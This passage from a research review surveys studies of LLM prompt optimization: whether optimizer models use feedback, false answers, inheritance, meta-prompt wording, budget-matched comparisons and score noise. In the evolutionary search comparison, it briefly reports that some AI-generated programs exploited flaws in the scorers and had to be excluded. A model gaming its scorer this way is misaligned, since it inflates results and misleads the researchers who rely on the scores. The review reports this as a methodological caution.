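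Web of Lies without answers is the main exception. Leaving the answers out significantly lowered accuracy there, under both forms of request, although replacing them with random ones did not. This seems backwards if the optimizer model learns the solution to each puzzle, since a wrong solution should do more harm than none. It makes sense if the optimizer model learns what kind of answer the scorer expects. Claude tended to give up on these puzzles and answer "unknown", which was usually wrong. A random answer would often contain a "yes" or "no" where Claude had written "unknown", and that is enough to suggest that it gives up too easily. With no answers, nothing in the feedback points to the problem. (One of the best prompts for this task went further and told the model never to accept "unknown".)

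Melcer and colleagues explain their overall results similarly. They think the optimizer model mostly adds advice about format and approach, such as reasoning step by step or being concise enough to stay within the length limit, and rarely uses anything specific to a single question. They also cite earlier research on worked examples in prompts, where random answers often worked about as well as correct ones.

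Chaining the critiques made little difference overall. It beat the single request on Web of Lies (p = 0.0037), but the single request may have been better on arithmetic (p = 0.030, just short of the significance threshold), and the two were similar on GPQA. If textual gradients worked like real gradients, chaining should have helped more consistently.

### What the statistics can rule out

A comparison that finds no significant difference is informative only if it would probably have detected a real one. Melcer and colleagues calculated this probability, called statistical power, for a large effect, defined as a gap between two conditions of 0.8 standard deviations between runs. The power was 0.79 for the unvalidated comparisons of correct and false answers but only 0.12 for the validated ones, so a validated comparison would miss a large effect about seven times in eight.

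The validated results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether false answers matter in a loop that also selects prompts. This is a serious gap, because most practical loops do select prompts. The unvalidated results are much better evidence, but they don't rule out a moderate effect.

One validated comparison did reach significance. When the training answers were false, making the validation answers false as well lowered accuracy on arithmetic (p = 0.024, with a threshold of 0.025). This was one of six exploratory tests, so it could easily be chance, but it is what we would expect if the code's selection step makes more use of correct answers than the optimizer model does.

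The researchers also replaced the answer key with a second language model that judged each response, and used the true answers only to improve the judge's prompt. False answers again had no significant effect in any of 12 comparisons, half of which had the same low statistical power.

### What a bare request can do

The bare request was "Rewrite the instructions... to improve its output quality and accuracy", with the current prompt attached. It raised accuracy on GPQA and arithmetic without showing the optimizer model any questions or results, so the gains came entirely from the model's prior. They also held up in the validated runs, with p-values below 0.001, because the effect was large enough to detect with only five trials.

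On Web of Lies, the bare request made performance worse. The test was for improvement, so its p-value above 0.999 indicates a clear effect in the opposite direction. General advice about careful reasoning apparently didn't stop Claude from giving up on these puzzles, and may have encouraged it to.

In the unvalidated runs, feedback from chained critiques did better than the bare request on all three datasets, although the paper's main text counts only Web of Lies and arithmetic, where the difference was clearest. On arithmetic, chained critiques also did better in the validated runs (p = 0.004).

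The critiques helped, but it hardly mattered whether the answers in them were correct, so most of the benefit must have come from the rest of the feedback, which included the questions and the task model's responses. An optimizer model can infer from these that the problems define their own operators, or that a response broke off before reaching an answer. In the shop example, customers' messages would show that people often mention two problems at once, even if the feedback left out which queue the staff chose.

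### A hundred steps on thirty questions

Neural networks that train for many passes over a small dataset usually overfit, so their accuracy keeps rising on the training data while it stalls or falls on new data. To look for the same pattern, Melcer and colleagues ran the chained method five times per dataset, each time for 100 steps, or ten passes over 30 training questions. They didn't find it, since accuracy on the training questions was about the same after ten passes as after one.

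One experiment repeated the long runs with false answers. A network trained on these answers would eventually learn to reproduce them, but the prompts never led the model to do so. This is surprising in one respect, because each false answer to GPQA was the option after the correct one. An instruction to choose the option after the one that seems right would therefore have scored well on the false training data, but the optimizer model apparently never wrote such an instruction.

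A likely cause of this result is the meta-prompt, which included an instruction to give guidance on improving the prompt but none to record facts. GEPA's meta-prompt and the one Yang and Shi used do include an instruction to record facts. Lack of space doesn't explain the result, since a prompt can easily hold 30 questions and their answers. Another possible cause is that Claude recognized some of the false answers as false. Ignoring false feedback is reasonable if the optimizer model has checked the arithmetic and found the answer wrong.

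The early plateau differs from OPRO's results, where prompts kept improving slowly over many steps. Melcer and colleagues suggest that older models made smaller changes at each step, while newer ones write a fairly complete prompt on the first attempt. They tested only one model, with one set of meta-prompts, and their results varied widely from run to run.

### Search where the prior is thin

Instead of tampering with the feedback, an experimenter can choose problems on which the model's prior is of little use. Good results would then have to come from feedback. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, did this for mathematical functions and for code. They describe an ordinary search algorithm as

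$$x_{k+1}=g(\theta_k),\qquad \theta_{k+1}=U(\theta_k,x_{k+1},y_{k+1})$$

where *x* is a candidate, *y* its result, and θ the numbers that determine what the algorithm tries next. The rule *U* adjusts these numbers after each result. For a language model the corresponding formula is

$$x_{k+1}=g(\theta,c_k)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, which stay fixed, and *c<sub>k</sub>* is the text it receives, including past results. Feedback can change what the model reads but not how it interprets what it reads. The same is true of an optimizer model that writes prompts.

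In the first experiment, three models each had 50 attempts to find the lowest point of an unknown function. They were given only the allowed range and their own past guesses with the results. The main comparison was with CMA-ES, a standard algorithm that samples points from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards the better ones. The table shows averages over the three models.

| Problems | Language model beat CMA-ES | Range explored by the language model | Range explored by CMA-ES |
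|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random formulas | 82 of 100 | 35% | 45% |
| 100 physical systems | 40 of 100 | 22% | 71% |
| 48 standard problems with two variables | 26 of 48 | 26% | 37% |
| 48 standard problems with five variables | 13 of 48 | 20% | 41% |

The models mostly made small changes to the best point they had found, even when asked to explore more systematically. In one test, each model saw ten random points and proposed five more. The next proposal was always closer to the best of the ten than to the most recent one.

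This behaviour is a poor search strategy on many problems, but it does use the feedback, because a model has to read the scores to know which point is best. The wins on random formulas also complicate the claim that language models do badly without a prior, since the models knew nothing about those formulas. Redko and colleagues explain that the formulas had many low points, so refining almost any decent guess was enough, while the physical systems had isolated low points that required a wider search.

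In the second experiment, models wrote kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors, in CUDA, a widely used language, and in TVM IR, a much rarer one. They revised the kernels over five rounds using compiler errors and speed measurements. More feedback generally helped in CUDA and hurt in TVM IR. For the harder kernels with small inputs, the share of gpt-oss-120b's programs that worked rose from 33% to 44% in CUDA and fell from 65% to 35% in TVM IR.

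On TVM IR with the benchmark's usual input sizes, the models performed roughly as well as MetaSchedule, a conventional search program that learns from its own trials. With unusually small inputs, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65 to 71% of cases. In a separate test, the models kept choosing the same few settings regardless of the input size specified in the request. Three settings accounted for up to 78% of the matrix multiplication kernels. Using a standard setting where it didn't fit made kernels up to 1.76 times slower.

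These results support the view that models fall back on familiar solutions, but they don't isolate the cause. The TVM IR task started from a working program, so revisions had more to break, and Redko and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differ in more than the language. The experiment also didn't test what happens when feedback is removed or falsified. Feedback usually helped in CUDA, where the prior was strong, which is evidence that the prior and the feedback work together.

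### Evidence that newer models do respond

Researchers have a similar disagreement about models that choose laboratory experiments. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) had models pick 128 genes to switch off in each of five rounds of simulated experiments, and shuffled the reported outcomes in half of the conditions. Across five datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 53 useful genes with real outcomes and 54 with shuffled ones.

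*Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) retested this with newer models and found that hiding the outcomes lowered every model's results. Hiding outcomes isn't the same as shuffling them, as Web of Lies showed. But *Biology-in-the-loop* also cites a 2026 study by Wainrib and colleagues that shuffled the outcomes and found that sufficiently capable models did substantially better with the real ones. The use of older models is therefore a plausible reason for the earlier result.

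The most direct evidence comes from *Prior or Feedback?* (2026), in which Chan and Mora Jimenez had DeepSeek-V4-Pro choose settings for adapting a neural network that simulates physical equations. The model's prior was strong enough that its first choice, made before it saw any results, typically beat 92% of randomly chosen settings. They then took records of past searches, swapped the scores among the earlier attempts, and asked the model for its next choice. The choice changed in all 18 searches, by about as much as changing one of the 12 settings completely. Writing the same scores in a different notation had no such effect.

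This method is more sensitive than comparing final scores, because a model can respond to feedback without doing any better. Chan and Mora Jimenez note that their test doesn't show whether the changes were sensible. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) describes a small prompt-optimization test with GPT-4o mini on a legal task, in which the optimizer model worked with or without a report of which answers its last edit had fixed or broken. With the report, an average of 3.1 training answers per round changed between right and wrong, compared with 5.2 without it, but there was no evidence that accuracy improved. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) likewise found no detectable advantage for repeated feedback over a single recommendation, though its data couldn't establish that the two were equally good.

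In other prompt searches, withholding detailed feedback hurt results. *Control-Data Flow Separation* (2026) compared an optimizer model that received only an overall score with one that also received feedback on each example. The added feedback raised results from 26.9% to 38.0% on a reviewing task and from 37.8% to 51.1% on insurance decisions. The insurance cases were synthetic, so the optimizer model may have had no other way to learn the rules behind them.

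### Ignored feedback, or tasks that need only general advice

It is hard to maintain that current optimizer models in general ignore feedback and write what they would have written anyway. Results on Web of Lies were worse when answers were missing, critiques worked better than a bare request for improvement, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed its choices whenever the scores changed. Ignoring feedback is still one possible explanation of the null results, and it fits GPT-4's critiques of false errors well.

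The other explanation is that the optimizer model had little to learn from the tasks. No three chemistry questions provide information that will help with the next 198, and Claude already knew the general advice that did help. Even an optimizer model that made full use of the answers would then write much the same prompt whether they were true or false. This explanation fits more of the evidence, including the gains from a bare request on GPQA and arithmetic. It also fits the results of *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI agents use records of their past attempts. Corrupting the detailed records usually hurt performance, while corrupting short summaries of lessons often did not. One reason the paper gives is that the model's existing knowledge is enough for some tasks.

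These results also suggest how false feedback could have no effect at a later stage. In one system, removing the summaries lowered success rates, but replacing them with meaningless symbols barely did. An optimized prompt also summarizes lessons, so the optimizer model might turn a false answer into a false rule that the task model then disregards. An experimenter couldn't tell from test accuracy alone whether the task model disregarded the rule or the optimizer model never wrote it, and would have to read the prompts as well.

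To separate the two readings, an experiment needs a task that depends on information the optimizer model can't already have. The shop's rule about late refunds would work, as would tasks whose labels or formats appear only in the feedback. The false answers should also be consistent, because random ones show only that the answers are unreliable, while a training set that always sends late refunds to "account" teaches a specific wrong rule. If the optimizer model learns from feedback, that rule will appear in the prompt, and accuracy on refund messages will fall when measured against the staff's real choices and rise when measured against the false ones. If it ignores feedback, neither accuracy should change. Both readings predict the same test accuracy on GPQA, so even a much larger experiment there couldn't distinguish them.

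## Experiments that vary the search or the optimizer model

False feedback does little harm when the optimizer model already has the information a task requires. Yang and Shi built most of their tasks around facts the model couldn't have in advance, such as the names of a company's support queues, and varied how the loop gathered those facts. They ran 1,750 searches on nine tasks and preregistered the experiment by recording their predictions and planned analyses before each batch.

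Some searches used parent inheritance, and others restarted from the seed prompt every round. The optimizer model received one of six kinds of feedback:

- nothing, which makes the loop a blind search
- the first four failures in the dataset
- four failures that differ as much as possible in form
- four random examples, whether the task model got them right or wrong
- a language model's summary of all the failures
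- a similar summary that also had to include correct answers

GPT-4.1 mini was both the optimizer model and the task model in most runs. Each condition had ten runs per task, and each run tested up to seven new prompts. On two tasks, the optimizer model instead wrote up to 11 versions of a short Python program, which ran without a task model.

### What the prior could and couldn't supply

The table gives average accuracy on test examples, from 0 to 1, for the seven main tasks.

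| Task | Seed | Blind search | Four failures, restarting each round | Four failures, with inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting dates in a standard format | 0.75 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.89 | 0.897 | 0.899 | 0.910 |
| Reading file sizes (program) | 0.21 | 0.738 | 0.767 | 0.929 |
| Reading durations (program) | 0.42 | 0.633 | 0.562 | 0.963 |
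| Labelling kinds of text, such as IP addresses | 0.00 | 0.279 | 0.408 | 0.917 |
| Replying to customers under company policy | 0.00 | 0.056 | 0.294 | 0.981 |
| Routing support tickets to queues | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.925 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.515 | 0.633 | 0.946 |

The optimizer model's prior knowledge was enough for the date task. Date conventions are common knowledge, and every blind search found a prompt with a perfect test score. Scores on the sentence task started close to the ceiling, and no kind of feedback changed them much.

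On routing, all ten blind searches scored zero. The optimizer model could guess sensible queue names, but the scorer accepted only the exact ones, such as "trust_safety" and "care". The reply task depended on details such as the company's refund window. Sampling more prompts would hardly have helped with either task, because the missing facts weren't in the model's prior.

The two programming tasks fall in between. GPT-4.1 mini knows many of the ways people write file sizes, so a blind rewrite raised accuracy on that task from 0.21 to 0.738. On durations, showing the optimizer model the same four failures every round gave worse results than showing it none. The failures covered only a few formats, and the model wrote code for those but left out others that it would have included without seeing any failures.

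### Building on the best prompt

Parent inheritance raised accuracy by an average of 0.238 across the seven tasks and four kinds of feedback in the original plan. The 95% confidence interval is 0.224 to 0.252, but it accounts only for variation between runs on these particular tasks. Treating the choice of tasks as random too widens the interval to 0.104 to 0.363. Yang and Shi deliberately left rules out of most of their seed prompts, which favours a loop that can collect them over several rounds. The effect was 0.088 on two public datasets.

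The routing task shows how inheritance produces the gain. There are six queues, and the first four failures reveal at most four of their names. A loop that restarts from the seed prompt gets the same four failures every time, so it can hardly route more than two-thirds of the tickets correctly. With inheritance, later rounds reveal the missing names.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from keeping earlier text and how much from seeing new errors. It also has no condition in which a blind optimizer model edits its own best prompt, so we can't tell how much a loop would gain by accumulating lucky guesses.

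Showing the optimizer model every failure at once partly substituted for inheritance. Loops that restarted each round but received a full summary with correct answers averaged 0.789, compared with 0.633 for restarting loops shown four failures and 0.946 for loops shown four failures with inheritance. When both loops used inheritance, the one given the summary led by 0.173 after two rounds on the five tasks with room to improve, but the lead was gone by the fourth round. The coupon-collector problem, in which a few failures per round miss whole types of error, therefore held back the four-failure loop only in the early rounds.

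Correct answers mattered a great deal on the replies. Yang and Shi first asked for summaries with examples of wrong answers but didn't ask for the policy each one had broken, and 125 of 156 summaries left the policies out. Accuracy with inheritance was 0.519, and it rose to 0.869 when the summaries were required to include the policies. In the false-answer experiments on GPQA, by contrast, the answers contained nothing that would help with other questions.

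Mixing successes with failures didn't help either. With inheritance, the average was 0.061 lower with four random examples than with four failures, presumably because examples the task model already gets right take up space that could have been used for errors.

### One sentence on Banking77

Banking77, the dataset of bank customers' queries, shows how much can depend on the meta-prompt. Yang and Shi used 12 of its 77 categories, with 24 queries for feedback and selection and 36 for testing. The seed prompt was "Classify the banking customer query." It didn't name any category, so it and all the blind searches scored 0.000.

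The variant with four failures and inheritance reached only 0.372, compared with 0.664 for GEPA. In the logs of the first round, the optimizer model saw four queries with their correct labels, but it often changed only the format of the prompt and didn't copy the labels. The new prompt then still scored zero, and because the code accepts only strict improvements, it kept the seed prompt and showed the same four errors again. Three of the ten runs improved in the first round, and two never got above zero.

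Yang and Shi's original meta-prompt lacked GEPA's instruction to copy task-specific facts into the prompt. It also contained a warning not to "hard-code expected outputs", which a model could take as a reason to leave the labels out. They added an explanation that the task model never sees the feedback and an instruction to "copy every task-specific fact the feedback reveals". After this change, all ten runs improved in the first round, and average accuracy rose to 0.856.

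Each category has two of the 24 queries, so a prompt that names four categories can get eight right. The code keeps that prompt, and the next four failures come from other categories, so three successful rounds can be enough to name all 12. The final prompts named 11.7 on average. With the same added sentence but no inheritance, all ten final prompts named exactly four categories, which allows an accuracy of about 0.333. These prompts averaged 0.317.

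The added sentence lowered accuracy from 0.653 to 0.592 on the other public dataset, which asks what kind of error a translation from German contains. The drop is only about two of the 36 test questions, but its confidence interval excludes zero. The seed prompt already listed all six possible answers, so the optimizer model had little left to copy except details of individual examples, which are unlikely to help with new ones.

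Yang and Shi wrote the sentence after reading the Banking77 logs and tested it on the same categories, so the gain of 0.484 is probably near the upper end of what such a change can achieve. The result still affects how we should interpret experiments in which correct answers made no difference, because the optimizer model in this experiment could see the correct labels all along, and whether it used them depended on one line of the meta-prompt.

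### Larger and better optimizer models

If the optimizer model's reasoning drives the improvement, a more capable model should write better prompts. Yang and Shi replaced the optimizer model, GPT-4.1 mini, with the larger GPT-4.1 on the labelling, routing and reply tasks and kept the task model the same. The change in accuracy ranged from −0.069 to +0.002 across five conditions. Inheritance still added 0.380 with the larger model.

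This null result has a narrow scope. A larger model has no more information than a smaller one about the names of a company's queues, and both can copy a name from an error report. The programming tasks depend more on the optimizer model's prior knowledge. On durations, blind search scored 0.954 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.633 with GPT-4.1 mini. These tasks used no task model, so the difference must come from the optimizer model. But on file sizes, Haiku did slightly worse, at 0.650 against 0.738.

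Early evidence suggested that the optimizer model needs a minimum level of ability. *Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) ran OPRO on GSM8K with small open-weight models, using the same model as optimizer and scorer. With Google's Gemini Pro, OPRO's prompt beat "Let's think step by step" by 76.9% to 71.3%. With Mistral 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B, OPRO's prompt scored lower, by 11 points for the 70B model. When asked to fit a straight line from past guesses, a task that GPT-4 had solved, Llama 2 13B responded that gradient descent wasn't working and proposed nothing. The smallest model was an exception to the pattern, as OPRO raised Llama 2 7B from 24.3% to 29.8% with the unhelpful-looking prompt "The correlation is present".

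The meta-prompt's wording also made a large difference in these runs. Across four versions of the instructions, the prompts that Llama 2 13B found scored from 10.4% to 31.2%. Because the same model wrote the prompts and was tested on them, a poor result could mean that it wrote bad prompts or that it couldn't use good ones.

Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, used GEPA to improve prompts for deciding whether a clinical note contains an error. They tried 28 pairings of optimizer model and task model, drawn from GPT-5 and six sizes of the open-weight Qwen3. After each mistake by the task model, the optimizer model received the faulty sentence and its correction. The table gives accuracy on the combined test sets.

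| Task model | Original prompt | After GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.9% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.8% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.6% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.8% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 53.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.3% | 51.4% |

The gain from prompt search depends on the task model's ability. The two smallest models scored near chance before and after the search, because no instruction could supply the medical knowledge and reasoning they lacked. The largest models gained the most, and GPT-5's gain was larger on real hospital notes than on the exam-style notes used in the search.

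The effect of the optimizer model is harder to interpret. On validation notes, the best optimizer was usually either GPT-5 or the same Qwen3 model doing the task. If only capability mattered, GPT-5 would have been best nearly every time. For the 0.6B model, GPT-5 was a much worse optimizer than the model itself. Myles and colleagues suggest overfitting caused this, but accuracy was so close to chance that there is little to explain, and they kept only one optimized prompt for each pairing of optimizer and task model.

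*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 optimizer models on eight tasks, two of which involved writing prompts for GPT-4o mini. Every model started from the same candidates and made ten new ones per round for 30 rounds. Models that were better at solving a task directly also tended to be better at optimizing for it, but some models with nearly equal skill at the task got very different optimization results. The successful optimizers made frequent small improvements to good candidates. Models that proposed more novel candidates did no better overall.

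A statistical model based on direct skill and the size of edits explained 20% of the variation in final scores. Adding the share of new candidates that beat their parents raised this to 37%. The increase is partly circular, because a search that improves on its parents more often will usually finish higher. A more convincing test replaced some proposals with ones from a model that had similar direct skill but improved on its parents less often. Results fell sharply in route planning and packing but less consistently in prompt writing, so the evidence is weakest for prompt search, the subject of this report.

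Developers can often afford a better optimizer model, because the optimizer uses comparatively few tokens, the units in which models read and write text. In Yang and Shi's GEPA runs, requests for new prompts used only 2% to 15% of all tokens, and testing prompts used the rest. If both roles originally cost the same per token, an optimizer model ten times as expensive would raise the total cost by 18% to 135%.

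### Equal budgets and repeated runs

Comparisons between search methods are unreliable when based on one budget and a few runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three methods that evolve programs, with GPT-5 mini as the optimizer model. They ran each method 40 times on each of five tasks, for 200 steps per run. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud servers, EvoX ranked last by expected score from one run and first by the best score from 40 runs.

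Such reversals can happen because repetition favours methods with variable results. If a developer keeps only the best of 40 runs, a method that usually does badly but occasionally does very well will beat a steady one. The best way to divide a budget also varied. On a scheduling task with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 steps, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 steps. Papers on prompt optimization typically report a single budget and at most a few runs, so their rankings may reverse just as easily with a different budget or more runs, although these experiments involved only programs.

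A follow-up, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026), compared the same three methods with blind search, a control that most prompt optimization papers lack. The blind search generated 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone. One step of evolution used about as many tokens as six blind attempts, because each request contains the current program and some earlier ones. When both used the same number of tokens, and programs that exploited flaws in the scorers were excluded, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons.

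The other three leads were between 23% and 28%. All of them came from the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. A good arrangement can be improved many times, so editing helps there. On the other four tasks, a fresh attempt was nearly as good as an edit.

In Oved and colleagues' comparison, evolution's average lead was 9% with equal numbers of programs and 7% with equal tokens. Unequal token use therefore seems to explain only a small part of the lead, although the researchers attribute much of evolution's apparent advantage to it. Removing exploits made a bigger difference, in one case cutting evolution's best score from five times the blind score to 1.02 times. The evolved programs were still improving when the comparison ended, so a longer one might have favoured evolution.

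For prompts, the token correction should usually be even smaller, because testing uses most of the tokens and a blind candidate goes through the same tests. Matching budgets by number of candidates is therefore reasonable, unless guided search produces much longer prompts. On the routing task, loops with inheritance produced prompts more than four times as long as those from loops that restarted, and used 57% more tokens.

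### Six methods against the unoptimized prompt

A method can beat its rivals and still be no better than leaving the prompt alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, gave six methods about 100 candidates each on four tasks, with 20 training questions and 100 test questions. APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder were among them. The other two were a method that adds worked examples to the prompt, in the style of DSPy, and the researchers' own PROSE. They ran each method three times per task. The first row of the table gives the unoptimized prompt's test score with Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other rows give each method's average gain or loss in points:

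| | HelpSteer2 | Feedback-Bench | WildBench | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the unoptimized prompt | 68.0 | 82.4 | 68.9 | 76.0 |
| EvoPrompt | +6.8 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Promptbreeder | +6.6 | +1.1 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| PROSE | +6.4 | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| OPRO | +5.8 | −1.0 | +0.1 | −1.3 |
| Worked examples | +1.8 | −0.5 | −3.8 | +0.2 |
| APE | +1.3 | −0.1 | −0.9 | +0.6 |

Of the 72 runs, 49% scored below the unoptimized prompt, but results differed greatly between tasks. On HelpSteer2, all six methods improved on the unoptimized prompt on average. If none of the 18 HelpSteer2 runs scored below that prompt, then about 65% of the runs on the other three tasks did. Most of the drops in score were small, and many could be noise.

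HelpSteer2 requires the model to grade answers against a rubric and report the grades in JSON. Claude Haiku can do this but writes ordinary prose by default, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call "can but doesn't". The three methods with the largest gains all found the same structure. The other tasks accept ordinary prose, which the model already writes well, so the optimizer model had little useful advice to add.

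APE, which doesn't build on earlier candidates, gained 1.3 points on HelpSteer2, while OPRO, EvoPrompt, Promptbreeder and PROSE, which do, gained between 5.8 and 6.8. Building on earlier prompts evidently helped. But EvoPrompt gained the most even though its optimizer model never sees a score, so the advantage needn't come from the model interpreting its results.

None of the six methods uses written critiques as ProTeGi and GEPA do, so the study doesn't show whether such methods would have done better. The results also depended on the task model. With Amazon's Nova Lite, four methods improved performance on Feedback-Bench, compared with one for Haiku, but only one improved performance on HelpSteer2.

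Zhang and colleagues recommend predicting whether optimization is worthwhile by writing 10 to 20 candidate prompts and testing them on 20 questions. If the best candidate scores more than two points above the original prompt, they advise optimizing. This rule separated HelpSteer2 from the other three tasks, but four tasks are very few to test it on. Two points is less than half a question out of 20, so luck alone could often produce such a gain. The rule might also miss a task like HelpSteer2, where about 100 candidates from APE led to a gain of only 1.3 points on the test questions.

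The same paper tested whether the prompts in a two-stage system need to be optimized jointly, an assumption that partly motivates methods such as TextGrad. The researchers wrote ten prompts for each stage and tried all 100 combinations on 30 questions. In six experiments, the best prompt for one stage never depended significantly on the prompt for the other. Choosing the prompts jointly would have gained at most 3.3 points over choosing them separately.

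### Fixed prompts with 30 training examples

A well-written fixed prompt is a harder baseline to beat than a plain seed prompt. *MAGE* (Singh, July 2026) compared several methods on difficult arithmetic problems, with GPT-4o mini as the task model, 30 problems for training and 50 for testing. The plain seed prompt scored 62.4%. Without any search, a generic step-by-step prompt scored 68.0% and a fixed prompt written for mathematics scored 70.0%.

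No reflective optimizer came close. OPRO returned its seed prompt in every run. GEPA's prompts averaged 34.0%, and prompts from MAGE, Singh's extension of GEPA, averaged 46.4%. MIPROv2 started from a ready-made step-by-step format that scored 71.1%, and it finished at 68.9%, a drop well within the variation between runs.

There are good reasons to doubt GEPA's 28-point loss. Singh attributes it to overfitting, but an overfitted prompt should do well on the training problems, and GEPA's prompt scored only 40% on them in the one run with published figures. In that run, the seed prompt scored 33.3% on the training problems and 62.4% on the test problems. Two samples of similar problems would rarely differ that much, so the code may have scored the two sets differently. Singh also flags some training scores as impossible for a set of 30 problems. The comparison used Singh's own new version of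 GEPA instead of the original. On a second benchmark, GEPA and the seed prompt tied at 79.2%.

The strong results for fixed prompts don't depend on these problems. A developer who compares an optimized prompt only with a plain seed prompt may credit the search with gains that a standard phrase would have produced.

Thirty examples are sometimes enough. On Banking77, 24 queries raised accuracy from zero to 0.856, because each correct label was a fact that applied to many future queries. Arithmetic problems rarely contain anything as reusable, and a good fixed prompt already includes general advice to work carefully.

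### Scores too noisy to guide a search

Some searches fail even with a large budget. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an optimizer model by reinforcement learning to write better prompts for Qwen3 4B. Accuracy rose steadily on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, but stayed flat on AIME math competition problems. GEPA produced the same pattern, so the training method was probably not the cause.

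Their explanation concerns the scores. A task model gives different answers to the same question on different attempts, so a prompt's score varies even when nothing has changed. For a large number of candidate prompts, the variance that a search observes in their scores is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)\approx \mathrm{Var}(p)+\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{KM}$$

where *p* is the probability of a correct answer, *K* is the number of questions and *M* the number of attempts at each. The first term measures real differences between prompts in average accuracy. The second is noise, with the bar denoting an average over prompts and questions. With 30 questions, one attempt at each and a 50% chance of success, the noise has a standard deviation of about nine points. A search can't reliably recognize a prompt that is two points better.

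The real differences between prompts were larger than the noise on IFBench but smaller on AIME. In a case like AIME, neither the prior nor feedback helps much, because the optimizer model's candidates all perform about equally well and the scores are too noisy to show which few are better.

Adding questions reduces the noise, but Gao and colleagues found that it can also shrink the real differences between prompts, because a prompt that helps with one maths problem may hurt on another and the effects cancel out. On AIME, the differences shrank faster than the noise. On IFBench, a good prompt tended to help with many questions at once, so adding questions did not have this effect.

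Gao and colleagues then trained on two AIME problems, the pair on which candidate prompts differed most. The resulting prompt improved accuracy on other reasoning benchmarks and also worked for a larger Qwen3 model. So a better prompt existed, but the search had not found it when training on all 30 problems. But finding informative problems takes a lot of computation. To measure the variances on AIME, they generated 128 answers to each of the 30 problems under 16 prompts, about 61,000 answers in total.

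## What optimized prompts contain

A test score can show that a prompt improved, but not which sentence made the difference or where the optimizer model got it. To find out, researchers have to examine the prompt's text, the search log and the answers that changed.

The prompt GEPA found for MATH-500 tells the task model to write only the final answer, to keep exact values such as 12π instead of decimals, and to give multiple-choice answers as a letter in brackets. It also includes a few mathematical facts, such as the link between determinants and areas. The bracketed letter is a quirk of the answer key, so the optimizer model almost certainly learned it from feedback. The mathematical facts are in many textbooks, so the optimizer model could have learned them in training.

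Giummarra and colleagues checked every test answer that changed when DeepSeek V4 Flash used this prompt. Of the 18 that went from wrong to right, 12 had originally hit the length limit without reaching an answer. The other six had been mathematically correct but in a form the scorer rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. The researchers found no case where the prompt corrected a reasoning mistake, so its mathematical facts may have contributed nothing.

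Text that clearly comes from feedback can also help very little. The same study tested SkillOpt, which builds up a document of advice for the task model to read with its prompt. The document included a special case about triangles with sides of 8, 15 and 17, evidently taken from a training problem. With DeepSeek, SkillOpt raised test accuracy by only 0.4 points.

### Which edits go with gains

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for patterns in about 20,000 prompt revisions from three frameworks (TextGrad, GEPA, and DSPy running MIPROv2), five models and 11 benchmarks. They recorded how much accuracy changed with each revision. The main analysis covers the 2,095 revisions from DSPy, and the other 17,708 served as a rough check on the direction of the results.

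GPT-4o rated each prompt from 1 to 10 on 12 features, such as clarity, irrelevant information and "metacognition", meaning instructions to monitor one's own reasoning. For each feature and type of task, Gong and Wen then calculated

$$\frac{\sum_{j\in A} w_jY_j}{\sum_{j\in A} w_j}-\frac{\sum_{j\in B} w_jY_j}{\sum_{j\in B} w_j}$$

Here *A* is the set of revisions that increased the feature, *B* is the set of the others, and *Y<sub>j</sub>* is the change in accuracy after revision *j*. The result is the average change in *A* minus the average change in *B*. The weights *w<sub>j</sub>* make the two sets more alike. If optimizer models usually add warnings to short prompts, the few revisions that add warnings to long prompts count for more, so that length doesn't distort the comparison.

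Twelve features and five types of task make 60 comparisons. About three of these would reach the usual significance threshold by chance, and 11 did. Only two survived a correction for the number of tests. A separate analysis looked for four kinds of inserted phrase, and two of its 15 comparisons survived. These are the four associations:

| Edit | Type of task | Difference in accuracy change | Datasets behind it |
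|---|---|---|---|
| More irrelevant or redundant information | Sequential | −6.0 points | One (joining the last letters of words) |
| More self-monitoring | Sequential | +6.2 points | The same one |
| Directives such as "make sure to" | Maths | −10.3 points | Two, but mostly MultiArith |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points | Two |

Gong and Wen describe all four findings as involving at least two datasets, but their breakdown shows that both sequential results come from one. The finding about irrelevant information is also hard to reconcile with the word counts they used as a rough check on their rating of irrelevant information, because longer prompts went with gains on the same dataset. The maths prompts started at an average accuracy of 97%, so a first edit could lower accuracy far more than it could raise it.

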